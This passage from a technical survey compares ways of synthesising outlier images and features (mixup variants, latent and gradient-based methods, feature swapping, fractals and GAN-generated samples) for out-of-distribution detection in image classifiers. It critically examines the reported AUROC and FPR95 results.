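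Zhao and colleagues derive this loss from mutual information, which measures how much an image reveals about its label. They aim to raise it for ID images and lower it for outliers, where they minimise an upper bound on it. The only part of the bound that depends on the network is $-\log(1-p_y)$. This term is never negative and the bound would hold without it, so reducing it tightens the bound but doesn't lower the mutual information itself. The derivation gives a reason to try the loss, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

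MIM's training is shorter, since Choi and Na only fine-tune an already trained WideResNet-40-2, another common image network, for a single epoch at a learning rate of 0.0001. For each batch, MIM computes the ordinary classification loss, blends images from the batch, alters the blends as described earlier, and computes their cross-entropy against the uniform target. It then updates the network using the sum of the two losses, weighted equally. Hendrycks and colleagues gave their outlier term half that weight to protect classification accuracy. MIM's accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.95% to 74.41% on CIFAR-100. Choi and Na call these changes negligible, but the 1.5-point loss on CIFAR-100 may matter to someone who chose the classifier for its accuracy.

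LCVD can also train a network from scratch, with blends in every batch from the beginning. Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches by average AUROC over their eight OOD datasets:

| Training set | From scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| SVHN | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 76.8% | 78.6% |

Their explanation is that blends still contain information about the ID classes, so a network that has not yet learned those classes loses confidence in real images while it learns to reject the blends. Fine-tuning was better on all three datasets, but they report no spread between runs, so the 0.7-point difference on CIFAR-10 could be chance. A stronger, practical reason to fine-tune is that it reuses an existing classifier.

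### How much the choice of label matters

To test the complementary label, Zhao and colleagues kept LCVD's blends on CIFAR-10 and changed only their labels. They tried four alternatives, all with ordinary cross-entropy: the true label of the starting image, a smoothed version of that label, a version softened by a temperature setting, and a list of random class probabilities. They report that complementary labels did 1% better, but don't say whether that means better than the best alternative or better than the average.

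A small margin is plausible for ten-image blends, even though the four targets differ greatly for two-image blends. When the target is the true label of the starting image, that image is one of ten with equal weight, and the blend doesn't show which one supplied the label. The network's best prediction therefore gives each class its share of the blend, which is also what mixup's soft label would be for ten images. In 87% of random ten-image blends, the most common class supplies two or three of the images, so the best prediction has a top probability of only 20% or 30%. Even the "true" label therefore trains the network to make low-confidence predictions.

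Training on random probabilities is also close to training on the uniform target described above. Cross-entropy is a sum weighted by the target, so if the random targets favour no class on average, the loss averages out to that of the uniform target, with more noise from one step to the next. This variant is therefore an indirect comparison between LCVD's label and MIM's. The complementary label does slightly better at $K = 10$, where the argument about large numbers of classes is weakest. Zhao and colleagues did not test the exact uniform target or repeat the comparison with two-image blends, where the label should matter most.

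In the reverse experiment, they kept the complementary labels but replaced the blends with rotated training images or Gaussian noise. Blends gave the best detection and rotated images the worst. A rotated cat is still a cat, so teaching the network to reject "cat" for that image interferes with classification. Gaussian noise avoids this conflict but is unrelated to the training classes.

### An extra class for outliers

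The targets for MIM and LCVD have to express "none of these" through the probabilities of the known classes. Adding an extra class, $K+1$, gives the network a separate output for "none of these", and the detector uses the probability of that class. Ravikumar and colleagues used this design.

They first tested a simpler version of the idea with existing detectors. They trained one ResNet34 normally and another with same-class blending plus an extra class that contained only Gaussian noise. They then scored both networks with MSP and two other detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each class. ODIN divides the logits by a constant and nudges the pixels towards higher confidence before reading the MSP. The OOD images came from SVHN, TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and LSUN (photographs of scenes). Each cell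 below gives the AUROC in percent for normal training, then for training with blends:

| Training set | OOD images | MSP | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.2 → 90.3 | 98.7 → 97.9 | 97.2 → 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.7 → 89.8 | 98.0 → 99.1 | 92.7 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 89.5 → 90.2 | 98.7 → 99.4 | 92.3 → 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.8 → 74.2 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 89.3 → 74.6 |
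| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 65.5 → 71.0 | 96.4 → 96.9 | 77.9 → 69.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 66.9 → 73.9 | 97.9 → 98.4 | 80.2 → 73.7 |

The AUROC fell in seven of the 18 comparisons. With ODIN on CIFAR-100, it fell for all three OOD sets, by between 6.5 and 14.7 points. Blending raised ODIN's AUROC in only two of six comparisons, although Ravikumar and colleagues write that it helps ODIN in most cases. The gains are also hard to attribute to blending alone, because the second network differed from the first in having an extra class as well as the blends. The only test in which they say both networks had an extra class was a small one on MNIST, where same-class blending raised the AUROC on uniform noise from 97% to 100%.

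Their full method fills the extra class with real outliers, which for the CIFAR classifiers came from SVHN and TinyImageNet. The AUROC on SVHN and TinyImageNet was 99.9%, but this is weak evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar inputs because the network had trained on images from both datasets. LSUN is a better test because it was not used in training. On LSUN, the method scored 92.0% with CIFAR-10 and 71.6% with CIFAR-100, compared with 91.0% and 75.8% for the MSP results they quote. Without Gaussian noise blended into the outliers, the method's LSUN scores were 89% and 66%.

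The drop from 99.9% to 71.6% shows how narrowly a network can learn an extra class. The output for that class responds to images like the training outliers, and the loss never forces the network to be less confident about images unlike them. If the extra class contained cross-class blends instead, the network could learn to identify them by their low contrast and ghosting. Ravikumar and colleagues did not test this, because they blended across classes only within the outlier data.

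### What ordinary mixup does to detection

Many classifiers already train with ordinary mixup, without outliers, to improve accuracy. Its soft labels lower confidence on blends, so it might also help with detection, and the first results suggested that it does. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested it on ImageNet classes it had never seen. Mixup with $\alpha = 0.4$ raised the AUROC from 80.57% to 83.28% on those classes and from 73.28% to 95.93% on Gaussian noise. The team noted that these experiments covered only two OOD datasets and one architecture.

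A larger comparison found the opposite. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested each on three OOD datasets, averaging over five runs. Mixup lowered the AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 3.3 points on average over all 12. It also lowered the AUROC slightly on ImageNet, from 55.97% to 55.54%. The largest drop came from a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

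| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14% | 88.61% | 96.00% | 86.44% |
| Mixup | 97.01% | 83.17% | 87.53% | 84.02% |
| RegMixup | 97.46% | 89.63% | 96.72% | 90.19% |

Pinto and colleagues traced the drop to low confidence on all inputs, including ordinary ID photographs. Mixup draws a new weight for every blend, and the weight is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network trains almost entirely on blended images with mixed labels and learns to make low-confidence predictions. To show this, they took 1,000 pairs of images from different classes, made 20 blends of each pair with evenly spaced weights, and measured how spread out the predictions were. A normally trained network was confident across the whole range, even halfway between two classes, while the mixup network was unsure across almost all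 of it, even near the original images. Detection needs a gap between ID and OOD scores, but neither network's scores differed much between the original images and the blends.

RegMixup adds the ordinary loss on an unblended image to the mixup loss on a blend. With this addition, the best value of mixup's $\alpha$ rose from about 0.2 to 10 or 20, so most blends became nearly equal mixtures. The network's predictions were confident near the original images and uncertain between them, and its AUROC was higher than with ordinary training in all 12 CIFAR comparisons. The loss has the same two-part structure as outlier exposure, but it uses mixup's soft label where MIM uses the uniform target. A label of 50% cat and 50% truck can therefore help detection if the network also trains on unblended images of cats and trucks.

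The two studies differ in their data and networks, so the STL-10 result may be correct for that setting. The strength of the blending also matters. On CIFAR-10, Thulasidasan and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.023 without mixup, 0.019 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 0.10 at $\alpha = 1$, where the network was underconfident. But good calibration on ID images doesn't ensure good detection. Most later results agree with Pinto and colleagues. In LCVD's comparison, for instance, mixup reduced the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 78.7% to 76.5%.

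Mixup's effect also depends on what the detector measures. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) trains a network to predict each label as a direction and a magnitude. Its detector treats a direction vector whose length differs from 1 as a sign of uncertainty. Adding mixup to training on CIFAR-10 raised this detector's average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 85.0% to 89.5%.

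In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that all used the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. Mixup and other strong regularisation squeezed the largest logits into a narrower range, so the scores of ID and OOD images overlapped more. Performance fell more for detectors that use the network's outputs than for those that use distances or statistics of its features. Among networks at least as accurate as the standard ResNet-50, detection tended to get slightly worse as accuracy rose, but the correlation was very weak (−0.08).

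*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, with ordinary mixup makes its feature vectors longer and OOD detection worse. It also finds that blends of dissimilar images can blur the boundary between ID and OOD for classes the network already represents well. To address this, the paper adjusts the distribution of mixing weights for each class according to how hard the class is to distinguish, and adds a penalty to the loss.

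## Mixing patches, features or outside images instead

A blend of two whole images may still show a real class, whatever label it gets, and a blend of ten is easy to recognise as one. Some later methods instead keep the background of a training image and destroy the object in it. Others work on features, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image before its final layer. Still others blend training images with images from outside the training set.

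### Removing the object from the picture

A photograph with its object removed no longer belongs to a class, but it keeps the contrast and texture of a normal photograph. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make outliers this way. Their method, KIRBY, removes the region that identifies the class and uses inpainting to fill the hole with background that matches the surroundings. They chose backgrounds because networks often give confident labels to unfamiliar images that share a background with the training images.

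Choi and Na, in *DMR* (2024), object that KIRBY often leaves traces of the object and can't do much with pictures that have no distinct object. Their alternative, Disentangling Marginal Representations (DMR), removes the class inside a generative network. It uses StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that turns a latent vector (a list of numbers) into a picture, and has four steps:

1. Train the generator $G$, then find the latent vector $E(x)$ from which it can reproduce a training image $x$.
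2. Average the latent vectors of all images in class $y$. This average, $\mu_y$, stands for what the images of the class have in common.
3. Subtract $\mu_y$ from $E(x)$. The remainder should describe the parts of the image that don't depend on its class, such as background and texture.
4. Average $k$ remainders, multiply the result by a factor $\lambda$, and turn it back into an image:

$$x^{O} = G\Big(\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(E(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\big)\Big)$$

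Choi and Na use $k = 5$ and draw $\lambda$ at random between 1 and 3. They describe $\lambda$ as a way to emphasise the remaining features, but it also offsets the loss of spread from averaging. If the five remainders are independent, averaging shrinks their spread to 45% of its original value, by the same calculation as for pixels. Multiplying by 2, the average value of $\lambda$, brings it back to 89%.

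The outliers then train a separate two-layer network, which reads the classifier's features and decides whether to reject the image. The classifier itself stays frozen, so its accuracy can't fall. Choi and Na compared the resulting AUROC, averaged over six OOD datasets, with those of KIRBY and their own earlier pixel-blending method, MIM:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel blends (MIM) | 97.03% | 89.34% |
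| Object replaced by background (KIRBY) | 96.28% | 91.81% |
| Latent blends, class average not subtracted | 95.27% | 89.80% |
| Class average subtracted, no blending | 97.65% | 91.80% |
| Class average subtracted, then blended (DMR) | 97.67% | 92.50% |

Most of DMR's gain over plain latent blends comes from the subtraction. Without it, latent blends did worse than MIM's pixel blends on CIFAR-10, even though a generator produces sharp images without ghosting. Some latent blends still clearly resembled a class, so manifold intrusion remained a problem. A generator may turn a mixture of a cat and a dog into a convincing cat, whereas averaging their pixels produces a blurred, unconvincing one.

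DMR takes considerable compute because it needs a trained generator. On CIFAR-10, the generator added 0.6 points over MIM, but only 0.1 when Choi and Na used a DenseNet-121 as the classifier. On CIFAR-100, the gain was about three points. With the DenseNet, however, DMR's 83.51% was hardly better than the 83.38% from using the ordinary classifier's largest logit as the score, which requires no outliers.

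### Using background features directly

The classifier already separates objects from backgrounds to some extent, so it can supply background features without a generator. Near its end, a convolutional network represents the image as a grid of feature vectors, each describing one region. The network averages the grid into a single vector, and the final layer computes the logits from that vector.

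Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply that final layer to each region separately. If a region of a cat picture gives "cat" a probability below a threshold $\delta$, they treat it as background. They then fine-tune the network with the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the length of the background vectors $z_i$ in the set $S$:

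$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z_i\in S}\max\big(\lVert z_i\rVert_2-\mu,\;0\big)$$

Feature vectors shorter than the margin $\mu$ incur no penalty. Shorter vectors lower confidence because the logits are nearly proportional to the features. With ten classes, if the top logit leads each of the others by 5, halving the feature vector cuts that lead to about 2.5 and the top class's probability from 94% to 58%.

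The threshold was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Each value equals $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, so a region counts as background if the network gives the true class less probability than a uniform guess would. Because the test uses only the true class's probability, a dog in a picture labeled "cat" may get a near-zero probability for "cat" and count as background, even though "dog" is a known class.

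Ye and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks with several detection scores. Their default is the energy score, $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, computed from the logits after clipping unusually large feature values. A low energy score, like a low MSP, is a sign that the input is OOD. The average AUROC rose on all three training sets:

| Training set | MSP, before and after | Clipped energy score, before and after |
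|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.09% → 96.61% | 93.29% → 97.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.25% → 88.16% | 88.30% → 92.31% |
| ImageNet-100 | 84.60% → 91.72% | 90.45% → 93.97% |

The fine-tuning took 30 epochs on CIFAR and 10 on ImageNet-100. Because the comparison is with the original classifiers, it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra training. The differences between the ImageNet-100 test sets do fit the explanation. The method had the lowest FPR95 of all those compared on two sets of scenery, whose pictures resemble the backgrounds of training images. It did less well on close-ups of textures, wrongly accepting 30% of them, compared with 8% for the best method.

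### Destroying the object with the classifier's own gradient

Backgrounds cause the most trouble when they predict the class. Waterbirds, a dataset built to study this, pastes photographs of birds onto other scenes, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. A network can do well by using the background, so it may confidently label an empty lake "waterbird". Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, calls such empty scenes spurious OOD inputs. The paper also covers fine-grained tasks, where unknown classes differ from the known ones only in details, as aircraft models do.

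Its method, ASCOOD, makes an outlier from a single training image:

1. Compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to every pixel, which shows how changing each pixel would change the logit.
2. Keep the largest gradient values, which should lie mostly on the object, and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply the result by a large factor $\alpha$ and add it to the image:

$$x^{O} = x + \alpha\,G_{\text{inv}}$$

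Here $G_{\text{inv}}$ is the remaining gradient. The large step ruins the object but leaves the background mostly intact, and its direction tends to raise the network's confidence in the original class. Training on these outliers with the uniform target teaches the network that a familiar background isn't enough to justify a confident prediction. The method needs no extra network or outside data, only one more gradient computation per batch.

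The 2024 preprint of *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi) reports a large improvement on the empty scenes of Waterbirds. FPR95 was 60.4% with MSP, 31.7% with the best of the 29 competing methods and 11.4% with ASCOOD. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed: it was 93.72% with ordinary training and 93.59% with ASCOOD.

Regmi also compared three ways to destroy the object, using the AUROC on unknown aircraft and car models. The first two rows below come from ordinary classifiers trained without outliers:

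| Training outliers | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| None, MSP | 80.53% | 87.12% |
| None, energy score | 85.80% | 86.83% |
| Object's pixels shuffled | 83.87% | 85.38% |
| Gradient subtracted | 83.64% | 86.27% |
| Gradient added | 89.75% | 91.86% |

Training on outliers made by shuffling the object's pixels or subtracting the gradient gave a lower AUROC than the energy score of a classifier trained without outliers, so ruining the object is not enough to make a useful outlier on these tasks. Regmi explains that subtracting the gradient lowers the true class's logit, so the network is already unsure about the altered image and learns little from it.

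Some of ASCOOD's advantage comes from standardising each feature vector before the final layer, which fixes the vector's length and limits overconfidence. On Aircraft, outliers made with added gradients still reached 88.73% without this step, so the outliers account for most of the gain there. In a test with shuffled pixels on CIFAR-100, the type of normalisation mattered more. Switching to standardisation from a common alternative, which scales every vector to the same length without centring it, raised the AUROC from 85.26% to 91.35%.

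### Sampling unlikely features

The methods so far start from particular images. A second approach models the distribution of the training features and samples outliers from regions where few of them lie. A feature vector has far fewer numbers than a large photograph. Low contrast and ghosting are properties of pixels, so a detector can't use either as a shortcut for recognizing these outliers.

Du, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), in 2022. According to *ARES* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025), VOS fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to each class's features. It then samples points where the likelihood is lowest, on the outskirts of the class. An additional loss, based on the energy score, trains the network to tell these points from real features.

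VOS needs no generator, but its benefit has been small in later comparisons. The table gives the average AUROC from two papers already discussed and from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, who worked with video. All three used the energy score for the classifier without outliers:

| Test | Training set | No outliers | VOS |
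|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.17% | 94.04% |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 83.64% | 79.03% |
| Ye and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 88.20% | 88.07% |
| Regmi | CIFAR-10 | 91.63% | 92.04% |
| Regmi | CIFAR-100 | 80.84% | 81.42% |
| Regmi | ImageNet-100 | 87.24% | 88.74% |
| Liu and colleagues | HMDB51 | 92.60% | 93.25% |
| Liu and colleagues | Kinetics-600 | 75.07% | 77.63% |

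VOS raised the AUROC in six of the eight comparisons, by between 0.4 and 2.6 points, and lowered it by 4.6 points in one. Each of these papers proposes a rival method, so there was little reason to tune VOS carefully. On CIFAR-100, VOS raised the AUROC in one paper and lowered it in another, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the setup.

### Mixing features instead of pixels

Mixup can also work on features. *Manifold Mixup*, a variant for ordinary training, averages the internal features of two examples instead of their pixels. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) treats such averages as outliers, which adds almost no computation. It draws the blending weight from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. Unless the weights are clipped, about 10% fall below 0 or above 1, which puts those outliers beyond one of the two source features instead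 of between them.

Liu and colleagues argue that feature mixup is fast but makes poor outliers, because some blends land among the ID features. Their method, Feature Mixing, is for systems that combine two types of input, or modalities. One of their systems uses video and optical flow, which records motion between video frames. Another uses camera images and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the scene as a cloud of points. A separate network processes each modality, and the system joins the two feature vectors before classifying them.

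Feature Mixing picks $N$ positions at random in each of the two vectors and swaps their contents. Suppose $N = 1$, the video features are (3, 0, 5, 1) and the flow features are (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4). Swapping the third video number with the second flow number gives (3, 0, 0.9, 1) and (0.2, 5, 0.1, 0.4). Every number is still a real feature value, but the two swapped numbers are now in positions where such values may be rare. The training loss then pushes the model's predictions on these outliers toward high entropy, which is greatest when every class has the same probability.

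A calculation like the one for contrast shows how Feature Mixing differs from mixup. If a single Gaussian is fitted to all training features, the squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the centre, allowing for the features' spread and correlations. The expected squared distance is $D$ for a real vector with $D$ numbers, but only $D/2$ for an equal blend of two independent vectors. Liu and colleagues give a proof that it is more than $D$ for Feature Mixing, because swapping moves the average and breaks up correlations between the modalities.

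By this measure, feature mixup makes vectors that are more typical than real ones. But a single Gaussian ignores the fact that features usually form a separate cluster for each class. A blend halfway between two clusters can be near the overall centre but far from every real example. The calculation therefore supports the claim about mixup but doesn't prove it. The same is true of the group's other evidence, a two-dimensional plot of the features.

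Liu and colleagues timed four methods on two jobs. The detection job was to make 2,048 outliers of 4,352 numbers each. The segmentation job, for systems that label every point of a scene, was to make about 90,000 outliers of 48 numbers each.

| Method | Detection job | Segmentation job |
|---|---|---|
| Feature mixup | 0.038 s | 0.019 s |
| Feature Mixing | 0.058 s | 0.013 s |
| NP-Mix | 0.545 s | 4.81 s |
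| VOS | 152.05 s | 61.49 s |

NP-Mix, an earlier method by some of the researchers behind Feature Mixing, uses information about neighbouring classes to spread outliers more widely. Feature Mixing was about nine times as fast as NP-Mix on the detection task and 370 times as fast on the segmentation task. VOS took about 4,000 times as long as mixup on the detection task, because it has to estimate a distribution over vectors of 4,352 numbers, with a covariance matrix of about 19 million entries, and then sample from it, while mixup only averages pairs of vectors.

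The mixup in these tests blends features, not pixels, so neither the timings nor the scores below apply directly to LCVD or MIM. The AUROC for each kind of outlier was:

| Outliers | HMDB51 | Kinetics-600 | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | CARLA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.60% | 75.07% | 86.98% | 82.60% | 57.24% |
| Feature mixup | 93.96% | 76.11% | 86.81% | 83.82% | 57.94% |
| VOS | 93.25% | 77.63% | – | – | – |
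| NP-Mix | 93.89% | 79.09% | 90.93% | 84.88% | 88.45% |
| Feature Mixing | 94.17% | 79.23% | 91.47% | 86.83% | 92.98% |

HMDB51 and Kinetics-600 are collections of human action videos, and each score is an average over four OOD datasets. The other three columns are segmentation tests on driving scenes. Liu and colleagues left VOS out of the segmentation tests because it was too slow.

On HMDB51, feature mixup was 0.2 points behind Feature Mixing and slightly ahead of NP-Mix, which doesn't fit the group's statement that mixup performs poorly in detection. But its FPR95 was worse, at 24.7% compared with 22.7% for NP-Mix and 20.0% for Feature Mixing. On Kinetics-600, its AUROC was three points lower than both.

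The evidence against mixup is much stronger in segmentation. CARLA-OOD consists of 245 simulated driving scenes with unfamiliar objects in front of the car. With mixup, the system still did little better than chance, while Feature Mixing raised the AUROC by 36 points. CARLA-OOD is also the cleanest of the three driving tests, because in the other two, vehicles are the unknown class but still appear, unlabeled, in the training scenes.

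Feature Mixing can also work with one modality, by cutting a feature vector in half and swapping numbers between the halves. On HMDB51 with video alone, the AUROC was 83.14% without outliers, 83.62% with NP-Mix and 84.41% with Feature Mixing. With LiDAR alone, the results were 85.82%, 86.79% and 88.81%, in the same order. Neither test includes mixup or uses still photographs, so the results don't show whether swapping features would beat blending them in an ordinary image classifier.

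### Bringing in outside images

Jung and colleagues think that both VOS and simple mixing keep outliers too close to the training data. Their method, ARES, pushes them further out with fractals, computer-generated patterns that show no objects. It first blends each training image with fractals or distorts it in other ways, keeping the image's original label. It then applies mixup to the features of these altered images, fits one Gaussian to all the mixed features, and selects the least likely ones as outliers. In their settings, the cut-off was the 128th lowest likelihood among 10,000 mixed features. A final loss separates the energy scores of these outliers from those of the altered training images.

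ARES had an average FPR95 of 8.6% on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 32.3% and 71.6% for VOS. But ARES trained for 500 epochs and most of its competitors for 100. When Jung and colleagues cut ARES to 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 rose to 13.5%. That is still far better than VOS but worse than the 9.0% they list for Dream-OOD, which makes its outliers with a diffusion model.

Removing one stage at a time shows which parts of ARES matter. These figures are for CIFAR-10 with one OOD dataset, LSUN:

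| Version of ARES | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.00% |
| Without sampling from the Gaussian | 6.75% |
| Without feature mixup | 7.05% |
| Without fractals | 11.25% |

Of the three stages in ARES, the one that adds fractals matters most. Without it, ARES did worse than VOS, which had an FPR95 of 8.38% on the same images. The effects of the other two stages are too small to trust, because the complete method scored 4.80%, 6.00% and 6.12% in different parts of the paper. The fractals may also help as ordinary data augmentation, since the classifier trains on the altered images as labeled examples, and this kind of augmentation is known to improve detection even without outliers. Fractals are easy to obtain and don't depend on the classes.

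Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) goes further and blends training images with real outliers. The result can lie close to the training classes or far from them, depending on the mixture, which should help in fine-grained tasks where ordinary outliers are too easy. It gives up the main advantage of blending, since someone has to collect the outside images first. Regmi compared it with plain outlier exposure, using scene photographs as outliers for Aircraft and Cars, and car photographs for Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The AUROC on the fine-grained or spurious OOD images was:

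| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 82.86% | 85.60% | 92.63% | 70.24% |
| MixOE | 83.47% | 90.19% | 88.09% | 74.31% |
| ASCOOD, no outside images | 89.75% | 91.86% | 97.40% | 86.50% |

Blending improved on plain outlier exposure in three of the four cases, most clearly on Cars, where FPR95 also fell from 60% to 42%. It made detection worse on Waterbirds. ASCOOD, which used no outside images, scored higher in every column. However, the outside images had little in common with the images to be detected, and better-matched ones might have narrowed the gap.

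Another method, diverseMix, blends real outliers with one another. The rationale is that a collection of outliers covers only some of the unfamiliar images a classifier may meet, so a network trained on it may fail on the rest, and blending adds variety with little computation. Like other averages, though, these blends can't produce kinds of image outside the collection's range.

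## Outliers from generative networks and gradient search

A generative network can produce new images, whereas averaging can only recombine existing ones. A gradient search can find inputs on which the classifier is wrongly confident.

### Training a GAN together with the classifier

In a GAN, a generator network turns a random vector into an image, and a discriminator network estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated. The discriminator learns to distinguish the two, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real, until the generated images resemble the training data.

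An ordinary GAN is therefore a poor source of outliers, since a perfect one would produce only ID images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, changed what the generator aims for. Their joint confidence loss (JCL) trains a classifier with weights $\theta$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ on one objective with three parts:

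$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]}_{\text{classification}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\text{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big]}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]}_{\text{realism}}$$

The classification part is the usual loss on labeled images. The uncertainty part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the classifier's output on generated images. It equals the cross-entropy used in outlier exposure minus the constant $\log K$. With ten classes, it is 0 for a uniform output and 1.85 when the classifier assigns 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others. The realism part is the standard GAN objective, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the uncertainty part.

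For the classifier, this is outlier exposure with generated images as the outliers. The generator has to satisfy the uncertainty and realism parts at once. Some invented values for a ten-class problem with $\beta = 1$ show how they combine. The generator tries to make the sum as low as possible:

| Generated image | Discriminator's probability of "real" | $\log(1-D)$ | KL divergence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
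| Convincing cat | 50% | −0.69 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| Shape at the edge of the cat class | 30% | −0.36 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| Random noise | 1% | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The discriminator accepts the cat as real, but the classifier labels it with high confidence, which makes the KL divergence large. The classifier has low confidence on noise, but the discriminator easily rejects it. The shape at the edge of the class has the lowest sum of the two losses, so the generator should learn to produce images like it.

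The argument assumes a classifier that is already unsure about images outside the training data. Lee and colleagues in effect use its confidence as a stand-in for the density of the data, but an ordinary classifier is often confident about noise as well. Its KL divergence is then large almost everywhere except between two classes, and the uncertainty part no longer shows the generator where the data end. JCL tries to solve this by improving both networks in turn:

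1. Update the discriminator to give real images a higher probability of being real and generated images a lower one.
2. Update the generator to lower the sum in the table.
3. Update the classifier on a batch of labeled images and a batch of generated ones, using the classification and uncertainty parts.
4. Repeat until the losses settle.

The discriminator's update in this procedure increases the objective. Lee and colleagues' argument that the procedure is certain to converge therefore fails, because it relies on the objective steadily decreasing.

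Their case for outliers near the data rests partly on a two-dimensional example. With 100 random outliers in a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident near the training points. With 100 outliers in a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the training points, even when tested across the larger square. The outliers in the smaller square are also 6.25 times as dense, so the example doesn't separate the effects of closeness and density.

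Tests with real outliers strengthened the case for generating them, because a classifier trained on unsuitable outliers learned to detect only those. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN's house numbers as outliers, its AUROC rose from 46.6% to 99.9% on SVHN but fell from 39.6% to 31.8% on TinyImageNet.

JCL needs no real outliers for training. On LSUN's scene photographs, it lowered FPR95 from 86.0% to 60.9% with CIFAR-10 as the training set, and from 53.7% to 1.1% with SVHN. Images from an ordinary GAN also helped in many cases, but images from JCL's generator worked better in every comparison.

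These gains probably overstate what JCL would achieve on unknown inputs. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate, and they report the best test result for each method. Their CIFAR-10 baseline was also weak, classifying only 80% of ID images correctly and separating TinyImageNet images from ID images worse than chance. Ravikumar and colleagues got an AUROC of 88.7% on the same task with an ordinary ResNet34.

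### What the generator misses

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tested JCL on data simple enough to plot, with two classes drawn from round clusters centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They counted any point more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD. After much tuning, the generator placed its samples close to the clusters, but the samples covered only part of the boundary around each cluster and lacked variety, so they did little to improve detection.

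In an earlier, similar experiment by Lee and colleagues, the samples did follow the boundary. Vernekar and colleagues point out that the classifier in that experiment had already trained on outliers near the data, so it could guide the generator to the boundary. But someone who already has such outliers doesn't need a generator to find them.

The objective doesn't require the generator to cover the whole boundary. The generator's loss is an average over its own samples, so it can be low even if the generator produces only one good kind of boundary sample. Vernekar and colleagues expect coverage to get worse with more dimensions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. JCL's result on SVHN suggests that partial coverage can be enough when the OOD images clearly differ from the training data.

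They also challenged the idea that low confidence near the data spreads outwards. In a second experiment, they replaced the GAN with hand-placed outliers close to the clusters and trained the classifier to give a uniform output on them. The classifier was still highly confident about many points far away, as Hein and colleagues' theorem on ReLU networks would suggest. When they assigned the same outliers to an extra "reject" class, the classifier correctly rejected the distant points. With outliers spread over the whole test area, both the uniform output and the reject class worked.

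That result supports using an extra class when outliers lie only near the data, but Lee and colleagues had tried one with their GAN and found it worse than the uniform target. Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the GAN's poor coverage caused this. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the hand-placed outliers didn't have the gaps that a GAN's samples have.

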